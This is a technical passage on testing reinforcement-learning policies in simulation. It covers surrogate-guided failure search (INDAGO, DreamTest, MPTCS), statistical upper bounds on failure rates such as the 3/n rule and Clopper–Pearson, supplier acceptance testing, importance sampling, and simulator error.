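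The INDAGO experiments tested three policies. One parks a car in a chosen space among parked vehicles, one makes a humanoid walk, and one drives a small car called DonkeyCar along a road using camera images. A parking configuration consists of the target space, the car's starting position and heading, and the set of occupied spaces. INDAGO changes the configuration step by step to increase the predicted probability of failure. To choose each change, it computes how much the predicted probability varies with each number in the configuration. If the car's heading has the largest effect, and a larger heading raises the probability, INDAGO increases the heading. It runs the policy in the simulator only at the end, on the configuration with the highest predicted probability of failure.

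The search can start from random configurations or from configurations in which the policy failed during training. The final policy may have learned to handle those failures, but a small change to a configuration could make it hard again. Starting from training failures found significantly more failures than starting at random in 8 of 12 comparisons, and was never significantly worse.

Each method proposed 100 configurations per environment. The table gives the average number that made the policy fail. The methods in the two INDAGO rows use old failures as starting points.

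| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a random batch (Uesato and colleagues) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The surrogates used for these results were poor classifiers. In parking, only 24% of the configurations the surrogate labelled as failures really were failures, and it missed 83% of the failures in the test set. This accuracy was good enough because the search needs only a rough direction, and the simulator checks the result.

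Biagiola and Tonella recommend the hill-climbing version of INDAGO, which finds fewer failures than the genetic version but more varied ones. Nearly all the genetic version's failures in parking belonged to one group of similar configurations. The paper's main result, 50% more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, compares averages of about nine and six across the three environments, and the two methods tied in parking. A much simpler baseline, which reruns the configurations that caused failures in training, produced 31 failures in parking, more than either version of INDAGO, but did worse than both on the humanoid.

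Training failures are less useful when there are few of them. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of policies in easier versions of the environments, which left only 17 usable training failures in parking and 13 in driving. They then had the surrogate predict how close each episode came to failure, for example how far the car strayed from the middle of the road, so that it could learn from near misses as well as failures. The search found 3 failures in parking, 12 on the humanoid and 10 in driving, while rerunning the training failures found 1, 1 and 2 respectively.

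*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) presents *INDAGO-NEXUS*, a later extension that searches for configurations that differ from one another as well as for likely failures, since genetic search tends to return many versions of the same failure.

### Simulating whole episodes in a learned model

INDAGO uses only the configuration and outcome of each training episode, but the training log can also include every observation, action and reward. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold. Given a configuration that has not been run, the network predicts the policy's first action, then the resulting situation, then the next action, and so on until the episode ends. At each step, it also predicts the probability d that the episode ends there and the probability y that such an ending would be a failure.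 It makes these predictions without running the simulator or the policy.

DreamTest turns such an episode into a score by weighting each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

score = e₁y₁ + e₂y₂ + e₃y₃ + …

eₜ = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₜ₋₁) × dₜ

For example, the model might predict that a parking attempt has a 10% chance of ending at step 1, a 50% chance of ending at step 2 if it gets that far, and a 100% chance of ending at step 3 if it gets that far. The weights are then 0.1, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and 0.45. If the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, because the car passes close to a parked vehicle at step 2, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. The model contains random elements, so DreamTest simulates several episodes for each configuration and averages their scores.

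Before comparing surrogates, Xu and colleagues checked the training logs that all of them learn from. The policy kept changing after each outcome was logged, so they reran logged configurations with the final policy and compared the new outcomes with the logged ones.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Logged as a failure, now a pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
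| Logged as a pass, now a failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of outcomes that changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

The shares in the last row look small because most configurations passed both times, but the logged failures were much less reliable. The failure rates that Xu and colleagues report imply that about 60% of the logged failures in parking and on the humanoid, and nearly 40% of those in DonkeyCar, no longer occurred with the final policy. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators can give different results when the same test runs twice. On the humanoid, about as many configurations changed from pass to failure as from failure to pass, which is what chance would produce. In parking, most of the changes were from failure to pass, as expected if the policy had improved.

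Evaluating a surrogate against the log therefore partly measures how well it predicts the failures of policies that no longer exist. Xu and colleagues report results with both the logged outcomes and the new ones. The first two rows of the next table use the new outcomes and give the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a surrogate ranks failures above passes. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate, which was 0.014 in parking. The other two rows give the number of new failures among 50 configurations that each method proposed, using the best combination of surrogate and search method in each environment.

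| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Ranking accuracy, best other surrogate | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| New failures, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures, best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

DreamTest found 29% more new failures in parking, 79% more in DonkeyCar and 22% more on the humanoid, though the humanoid gain was not statistically significant. These figures come from groups of ten world models whose scores Xu and colleagues averaged. Hill climbing was the best search method in parking, while ranking 3,000 random configurations worked best in DonkeyCar. A tester with a new policy wouldn't know in advance which search method to choose, and could easily get a smaller benefit.

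Simulating the episode mattered most where failure depends on a long series of events. When Xu and colleagues removed the simulation and predicted failure directly from the network's internal summary of the configuration, ranking accuracy in DonkeyCar dropped by more than half. On the humanoid, accuracy hardly changed, probably because the starting position of the joints largely determines whether the robot falls.

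The table reports new failures. A search that starts from old failures can propose the same configurations again, and earlier experiments counted these as discoveries. In one of DreamTest's DonkeyCar experiments, genetic search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Some of the 42 DonkeyCar failures in INDAGO's results may also have been copies. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new if its configuration, with numbers rounded to four decimal places, doesn't match that of any logged failure. This still allows near-copies, so they also grouped the failures by the policy's behaviour. DreamTest generally covered more groups than the other surrogates, although genetic search in DonkeyCar was again an exception.

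The world model is only a rough copy of the simulator. In DonkeyCar, the model's simulated car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real run would have crashed. This lowers the scores but can leave their order intact, which is enough for choosing tests. Xu and colleagues deliberately trained the model on extra failures, so the scores aren't failure probabilities and a tester can't average them to get a failure rate.

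Each world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, and the best results need ten models. Xu and colleagues compare the methods by failures per simulated test rather than per hour, which is the right measure when each test requires a physical robot or a slow simulator. But the spacecraft simulator is fast, so random testing could run a very large number of landings while the world models were still training.

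### Selecting tests with many policies

INDAGO and DreamTest look for the failures of one policy, so a developer who retrains the policy has to repeat most of the work. Betten and colleagues instead try to build a reusable collection of tests that will be hard for any policy trained on the task. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), takes candidate tests from another source, such as MDPFuzz, runs a group of existing policies on each one, and keeps the tests that are difficult but solvable.

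The difficulty of a test case x for a group Π of m policies is:

difficulty(x, Π) = S(x) × (O(x, π₁) + O(x, π₂) + … + O(x, πₘ)) / m

O is the oracle's verdict, which is 1 for a failure. S(x) is 1 if at least one policy in the group passes and 0 if they all fail.

With five policies, a test case that two of them fail has a difficulty of 2/5 = 0.4. If four fail, the difficulty is 0.8, the highest possible score. If all five fail, the sum is 5/5, but S(x) is 0 and so is the difficulty, because nobody has shown that the test can be passed. A sixth policy would raise the highest possible score from 4/5 to 5/6, an increase of only 0.03. Evaluating each candidate would then take 20% more computation.

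Differences between training runs make a policy harder to explain, but they are useful here because identical policies would all pass or all fail a given test. Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They ranked the policies by reward and assigned them alternately to a selection group and an evaluation group, starting with the best in the selection group. They used 15 selection policies to choose the tests, then ran the tests on 20 evaluation policies of similar strength. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps.

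For comparison, they also selected tests that a single policy had failed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the evaluation policies' average failure rate was on the tests selected using 15 policies than on those selected using one.

| Source of candidates | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 23 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| MDPFuzz | 5 | 17 | 10 | 6 |

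In Seaquest with genetic search, for instance, the average failure rate rose from 77% to 92%. The gain depends on how many weaknesses the policies share. When Betten and colleagues built the tests from one policy's failures alone, about 88% of the evaluation policies failed the average Space Invaders test, so most of that policy's weaknesses were widespread. In Breakout only about 25% did, which suggests that most of the failures were specific to the one policy.

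The solvability check removed between about 10% and 60% of the candidates, depending on the game and the source, because no policy in the group passed them. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these were impossible. The comparison also applied the check to the tests from a single policy. A developer with only one policy couldn't run the check, and might spend days trying to fix a failure that no policy could avoid.

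Biagiola and Tonella dealt with solvability in other ways. They wrote rules that exclude impossible configurations, such as a parked car in the target space, and later trained the policies further on the failed tests to see whether they could learn to pass them. Rules take little effort, but the developer must anticipate every kind of impossible configuration. Using a group of policies avoids this, but if every policy has the same weakness, they all fail and MPTCS discards the test. These may be the failures a developer most needs to know about. A tester could keep the rejected tests and look for solutions with the kind of policy-free search that Tappler and colleagues used.

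Choosing only the hardest tests also makes a collection repetitive. Betten and colleagues sort the candidate tests into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their first action, then keep the hardest test in each cell. Compared with keeping the 2,500 hardest tests, this raised the number of distinct situations per test from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders but slightly reduced it in Breakout.

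The evaluation policies came from the same training script as the selection policies, so the results support reusing the tests on further policies of the same kind. Policies trained with a different learning algorithm or given different observations might have other weaknesses, and the experiments did not include such policies.

### When the tests become training material

Gross and colleagues draw the workflow as a loop in which faulty policies go back for retraining and the rest go on to deployment. If every round uses the same tests, a policy can reach deployment by learning to pass those particular tests. The tests are then no longer independent evidence about the policy, because they helped shape it.

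This objection applies to passes, not failures. If a spacecraft crashes after a push that another policy can handle, the crash is a fault no matter how the tester found it. But a pass on a test the policy trained on shows only that the training worked for that test.

Uesato and colleagues tried rerunning old training failures as a search method. One of their five humanoid policies passed every starting pose that had caused a fall during training, but still fell from other poses. The driving policies passed all the old failures that the test generator could have produced, but still crashed on between one track in 200 and one in 2,700. A developer who tested only on the old failures would have concluded that these policies had no faults left.

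Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on all the failing configurations that each method had found, and in every environment the policy learned to pass them. This is good evidence that the tests were solvable, which is what the researchers wanted to know. It doesn't show that the policies became safer in general, because they were tested on the same configurations they had just trained on.

The best evidence of a wider improvement is still the aircraft experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which a new search after retraining found far fewer collisions. The encounters were new, so the networks can't simply have memorised the old ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied set of failures could make retraining more effective, but they did not test this.

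Retraining can also make a policy fail in configurations it used to handle. In the parking log, the final version of the policy failed in 20 configurations that an earlier version had passed. A developer who retrains on failures should therefore also rerun the configurations that earlier versions passed.

Choosing between policies by their test results also weakens the evidence, even if no policy trains on the tests. Suppose ten policies all have a true failure rate of 5%, and a developer runs each one on its own set of 100 random tests. The best result will show about two failures on average. The developer will pick that policy and believe it fails 2% of the time, when its true rate is still 5%. The best score becomes more misleading as the number of policies grows.

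Choosing between policies is still worthwhile when they differ in reliability. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 never fell, so the tests could not distinguish between them. When the researchers used the surrogate to choose harder tests, the estimates soon ruled out the weak versions and led to a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

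Developers can respond to the objection by holding some tests back for a final evaluation. Simulators make this easy, since a generator of tracks or starting poses can produce as many new ones as a developer wants. If a developer retrains the policy after the final set reveals a failure, the next final evaluation needs another new set.

Holding tests back is harder with reusable collections such as the one from MPTCS, because developers would run the same collection repeatedly. Each time they change a policy because of the results, a good score becomes less informative. They could reserve some cells of the grid for a final evaluation, or build a second collection from new candidates.

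New random tests also have the original problem that good policies rarely fail them. A humanoid policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 new random tests without a fall. A policy that falls ten times as often still has about a 91% chance.

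## What failure-free simulated runs prove about failure rates

A policy that has completed 1,000 random runs without a failure may still fail. Testers can use those runs to calculate a statistical upper limit on its failure rate, but the limit holds only for the simulator and the distribution of configurations they used. The limit shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows and never reaches zero, because only a proof covering every configuration could rule out failure.

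### The 3/n bound

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. It passes one run with probability 1 − p, and all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To get an upper limit, the tester finds the value of p at which the probability of a clean record has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

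p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 landings without a crash, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such 1,000-landing tests would finish without a crash. The 95% is not the probability that the policy's failure rate is below 0.3%, which would also depend on what the tester knew about the policy beforehand.

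Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it for side effects that never occurred during a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. The limit is about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

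The imaginary spacecraft policy that crashes after 1% of pushes has a 37% chance of surviving 100 random landings, so 100 landings without a crash are weak evidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 landings without a crash. A rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Good policies often fail this kind of test. A policy whose failure rate exactly meets the target of 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. A tester who doesn't want to reject so many good policies has to allow some failures and do more runs.

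### Runs with some failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If a policy fails with probability p, the probability of exactly j failures in n runs is:

P(X = j) = C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. After k failures, a 95% interval for the failure rate p excludes rates that would make this result surprising. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the p at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

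Suppose the spacecraft crashes in 5 of 1,000 landings. The observed rate is 0.5%, and the interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. The imaginary policy, whose true rate is 1%, could have produced this result.

A tester who needs only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% error probability to it, which lowers the limit from 1.16% to 1.05%. With no failures, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the method again gives the 3/n bound.

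| Crashes in 1,000 landings | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

A small number of runs leaves a wide interval around the estimated success rate. In a blog post about its robot benchmark RoboLab, NVIDIA gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 runs. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. Two policies whose success rates differ by five percentage points could therefore be ranked in the wrong order if each is tested on only 70 runs.

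### Accepting or rejecting a supplier's policy

A buyer may have to judge a policy that a supplier provides only as an online service, which takes observations and returns actions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this situation. One of its examples is a mobile network whose operator buys control software from several companies.

In CORE-RL, a run fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost goes over a budget. Counting both as failures keeps a policy from looking safe just by ending every run early. The buyer accepts the policy if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%.

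GS and colleagues trained 12 policies, using four learning algorithms on three simulated tasks, and ran each policy 10,000 times without noise. Only two passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises unsafe behaviour during training. The table compares the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies with a car policy trained with PPO, a common algorithm without that penalty.

| Policy | Task failed | Over safety budget | Either | Upper limit | Decision |
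|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Accept |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Accept |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Reject |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | Reject |

The TRPO-Lagrangian car policy failed in fewer than 5% of 10,000 runs but was still rejected, because that many runs couldn't rule out a true failure rate just above 5%. It was also rejected because GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence in the limits for nine noise settings at once. They divided the permitted 10% chance of error equally among the nine, so each limit had to hold with about 98.9% confidence. Without this correction, the limit for the car would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. The stricter limit is right for a buyer who will rely on all nine results.

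CORE-RL also gives a guaranteed lower limit on average reward, but this limit is far less useful. The point robot's average reward was about 22, while the guaranteed minimum was −278. The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of possible total rewards, and the published figures imply a range of 20,000.

GS and colleagues suggest that buyers could save time by starting with a few runs and adding more while acceptance still looks possible, but this weakens the guarantee. At 90% confidence, a policy meets the 5% limit with no failures in 45 runs, one failure in 77 or two failures in 105. A buyer who checks at each of these points gives the policy three chances to pass. If its true failure rate is 5%, it has a 9.9% chance of passing at 45 runs, a further 4.6% chance at 77 and a further 3.1% at 105. The total is about 18%, nearly twice the 10% that 90% confidence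 allows. The buyer can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by using a stricter limit at each check.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) focuses on how badly a policy breaks a rule. A regulator writes each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how values change over time. For the rule "speed must stay below 90", a run's score is the smallest value that 90 − speed reaches during the run. A run that peaks at 80 scores 10, and one that peaks at 102 scores −12. Rules can also include deadlines, such as returning to the track within 60 steps of leaving it.

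The regulator runs the policy 100 times and reports the share of runs that satisfy each rule, the worst score and the average score among violations. The developer then changes the reward and retrains. Sakano and colleagues tried this with policies for Mario Kart and a small wheeled robot, using three rules for each.

| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: speed limit | 30% | 83% |
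| Kart: stay on track | 8% | 99% |
| Kart: wait to accelerate after a turn | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

These gains average 39.5 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 43.8, apparently based on a caption that lists the gain for sharp turns as 53 points, while the table lists it as 27.

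Results improved for every rule after retraining, but they are poor evidence that any failure is rare. The best result in the table, one violation in 100 runs, is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. That violation was also as severe as the worst one before retraining (both scored −19), which a count of failures alone would not show. ROVER gives no confidence limits, and Sakano and colleagues leave the coverage of situations and the search for rare events to other methods.

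### Conditions for a valid limit

The formulas behind these limits assume independent runs. Repeating a test case with the same seed adds no information if the simulator is deterministic. In the older spacecraft simulator, the wind continues from one episode to the next, so a tester who runs 1,000 landings in 20 sessions might get much the same wind throughout each session. If the wind alone decided whether the craft crashed, the tester would have only 20 independent results, and the upper limit would be 14% instead of 0.3%. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state before every run to avoid this.

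The runs must also all test the same policy. If a developer completes 2,000 clean runs, retrains the policy and completes 1,000 more clean runs, the limit for the new policy is 3/1,000, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. Choosing between policies requires a correction like the one for the nine noise settings. To have 95% confidence in the limits of ten policies at once, the tester should use a limit of about 5.3/n for each policy with n clean runs, and can then pick whichever policy looks best.

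The limit also holds only for the distribution of configurations tested. If no configuration is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most five times the limit.

Noise is part of this distribution too, and small changes to it can greatly change the failure rate. The four-legged robot policy that CORE-RL accepted failed in 0.8% of runs with clean observations. When GS and colleagues added uniform noise, scaled to 5% of each observation's range, it failed in 91%. With what they call adversarial noise, at a nominal size of 6%, it failed in 3%. The adversarial noise was probably much weaker, because its size seems to be an absolute amount rather than a share of the range. A buyer would need to know which kind of noise is closer to that of the real sensors before relying on either result.

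The oracle must also recognise failures. The PPO car policy completed its task in all 10,000 runs, but it exceeded the safety budget in almost a fifth of them. A tester whose oracle checked only task completion would have concluded that the policy's failure rate was below 0.05%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises that when a drug trial reports no side effects, readers should check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how long they followed the patients.

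### One failure in a billion hours

For some systems, even a million clean runs would be far too few to show that the failure rate is low enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. A target of one failure in a billion hours is ten times less strict, but by the 3/n rule, demonstrating it still requires three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years.

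Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected extrapolation as a way around the problem. In this approach, testers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and project the trend forward. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Extrapolating from a few rounds of retraining would be at least as risky, since retraining can also introduce new failures.

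The other is to run three versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The Space Invaders policies that Betten and colleagues trained also shared most of their weaknesses, so a vote would have helped little.

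Butler and Finelli did allow for an exception, which matters for simulators. The expected testing time until the first failure is:

time = R × K × t / P

R is the computing time per input, K the number of inputs per hour, t the mission length in hours, and P the allowed probability of failure. With R at a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives one input per day needs only 1.32 years. They considered the shorter time irrelevant to flight control, because flight control systems receive at least ten inputs per second and usually need most of their computer's capacity, so they can't run much faster than real time. They also pointed out that someone has to judge every output.

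A simple simulator with an automatic oracle avoids both difficulties. If one processor simulates spacecraft landings 200 times faster than real time, 10,000 such processors would complete three billion simulated hours in about two months. But with a simulator as slow as the one in the driving tests by Pang and colleagues, the three million clean runs needed to claim a failure rate below one in a million would take 14 months.

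Specialists in software reliability have generally accepted that testing has this limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

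### Importance sampling

Butler and Finelli assumed that failures are as rare in testing as they are in use. A tester with a simulator can make failures more common and then correct for the change, which can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

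Let D(x) be the probability density of a test case under the stated distribution, and Q(x) its density under the distribution that the tester actually samples from. Importance sampling gives each test case a weight:

w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)

The estimate is the average of the weighted verdicts:

p̂ = [w(x₁) × O(x₁, π) + … + w(xₙ) × O(xₙ, π)] / n

A test case that the tester samples ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. The average is correct over many repetitions because Q cancels out of the expected value, where each x contributes Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × O(x, π) = D(x) × O(x, π).

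Suppose the tester suspects that the spacecraft has trouble with pushes of more than 600 to the right and more than 600 downwards. This region covers 4% of the square and contains the dangerous corner, which covers 1% of the square. The tester runs 500 landings with pushes from the suspect region and 500 with pushes from the whole square. About 125 landings in the first group crash (a quarter), and about 5 in the second (1%).

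Inside the suspect region, the sampling density is 0.5/0.04 + 0.5 = 13 times the original, so each crash has a weight of 1/13. The estimate is 130 × (1/13) / 1,000 = 1%, which is correct. Ordinary random testing would need nearly 15 times as many landings to be equally precise.

The estimate is unreliable if Q rarely reaches some of the failures. Suppose an unsuspected second fault causes crashes in another 0.5% of the square, so the true failure rate is 1.5%. A very confident tester samples from the whole square only once in 1,000 landings and otherwise stays in the suspect region. If 200 testers each ran 1,000 landings this way, about one of them would hit the second fault. The other 199 would each see about 250 crashes, estimate a failure rate of 1%, and calculate a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points. The one who hit it would see a crash with a weight of 1,000 and estimate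 a failure rate of 101%. The 200 estimates would average the correct 1.5%, but none of them would be useful by itself.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even though the search finds many more failures than before. If Q never reaches the second fault, more runs will not correct the error.

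Long runs cause a similar problem when the tester changes the odds at every step, for instance by making gusts of wind more likely. The weight of a run is then the product of the weights of its steps. If each step's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average weight after 100 steps is still 1, but a typical run has a weight below one in a million, so a few runs with enormous weights determine the estimate.

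Testers usually protect against this by drawing some of the tests from the original distribution, as in the first spacecraft example. If a share α of the tests comes from the suspect region, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With half the tests drawn from the whole square, the maximum weight is 2, and the tester would expect to see the second fault two or three times in 1,000 landings.

Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to weighted results, because each run now contributes a weight and not simply 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that does:

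upper limit = p̂ + √(2V × ln(2/β) / n) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted verdicts, W is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence level. With few runs, this guarantee gives a looser limit than ordinary random sampling does. In the first spacecraft example, 1,000 weighted landings give a 95% limit of about 2.9%, compared with 1.7% for ordinary random landings with the expected ten crashes. At 100,000 landings, the weighted limit is slightly lower, at 1.04% compared with 1.05%. If none of the n weighted landings crashes, the limit is about 17/n, nearly six times the 3/n for ordinary landings.

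On a simulated cruise-control system with a failure rate of 0.845%, Dietrich and colleagues found that their limit approached the true rate much faster than the limit from ordinary testing did. On a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million samples gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary testing. Their model of the failure region missed some failures, which reduces the benefit.

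The tester also has to find the dangerous region before sampling from it. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that methods which train a surrogate before estimating the rate usually can't reuse the training runs in the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore only a partial answer to Butler and Finelli's argument. It can save many runs if the tester knows where the failures are, but it can't show with few runs that there are none elsewhere.

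### Why a search result isn't a failure rate

Importance sampling needs the density Q(x) for every test case to compute its weight. A fuzzer or genetic search seldom provides this density, because each new test depends on the results of earlier tests in a complicated way. Uesato and colleagues could estimate a failure rate from a biased choice of tests because they had set the probability of accepting each situation themselves.

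In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based method found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing had found none. The number of failures found doesn't measure how often the truck would fail on the road.

The same problem applies to a search that finds no failures. 5,000 clean tests from a fuzzer aren't necessarily better evidence than 5,000 clean random tests, even though the fuzzer is designed to cause crashes. A search guided by reward can miss the spacecraft's dangerous corner altogether, and the 3/n bound doesn't cover such a search. The simplest solution is to search for faults first and then estimate the finished policy's failure rate from a separate random sample.

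### Errors in the simulator

All these limits concern the failure rate in the simulator. To say anything about the real machine, the tester needs to know how different the two are. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d = max over all events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|

Here the distributions are over whole trajectories, including the choice of configuration. "The run fails" is one such event, since the oracle divides all trajectories into passes and failures. Its probability can therefore differ by at most d:

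p_real ≤ p_sim + d

After n failure-free simulated runs, the real failure rate is below about 3/n + d with 95% confidence, where d is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. More runs reduce only the first term. Suppose one real landing in 200 involves a stuck thruster, which the simulator never produces, and everything else matches. Then d is 0.5%. After 600 failure-free landings, the upper bound is 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%. After a million, it is still just over 0.5%, and if every stuck thruster causes a crash, the real failure rate is at least 0.5%.

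Small errors in the simulator can add up over a run. If its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε at each step, then d can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ after T steps. An error of one in 10,000 per step could make d almost 10% over a 1,000-step landing.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every difference between simulator and reality turns a pass into a failure. Many differences are harmless but still count toward d. If real positions always differ from simulated ones in the sixth decimal place, the two sets of trajectories never match exactly, so d is 1 and the limit is useless. The tester can get a smaller d by comparing only the quantities that the oracle uses, such as the speed and position at touchdown. The inequality still holds, because those quantities determine whether the run failed.

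The tester still has to find out how large d is, and researchers comparing simulators with real machines have found sizeable differences. To claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the tester would need a simulator with an error smaller than that rate. Showing by experiment that the error is this small would take about as many hours on the real machine as Butler and Finelli calculated for testing the system directly.

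## What formal verification adds to testing

Formal verification can rule out a failure within a stated set of situations, which simulated runs cannot do, however many of them pass. An engineer specifies the set and what must never happen in it, and software then shows by calculation that no situation in the set leads to that result.

To prove a claim about whole runs, the engineer also needs a mathematical model of the environment. So far, such proofs have mostly covered small environments, short time spans, or simplified versions of the policy or the simulator.

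### Proofs about a single decision

Some proofs concern only what a policy does at one moment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. The network f turns an observation into a score for each action, X is a set of observations, and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the requirement if:

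f(x) ∈ Y for some x in X

For the spacecraft, X might contain every observation in which the craft is upright, near the ground and falling fast. Y would contain every output that gives "do nothing" the highest score. A proof that no x in X produces an output in Y rules out this mistake for every observation in X. The proof uses only the network's arithmetic, not the simulator.

A solver can search X for a violating observation, which gives the developer a concrete failure to examine. Alternatively, bound propagation computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce from X. If that range lies entirely outside Y, the policy is safe on X.

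Suppose a tiny policy receives two numbers, sideways drift d and tilt t, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, d − t)

h₂ = max(0, t − d)

Many neural networks consist largely of units like these, called ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. The policy's score for the left engine is h₁ + h₂, and its score for the main engine is fixed at 1.6 to keep the example small. The policy fires the engine with the higher score, and the engineer wants to prove that it never fires the left one.

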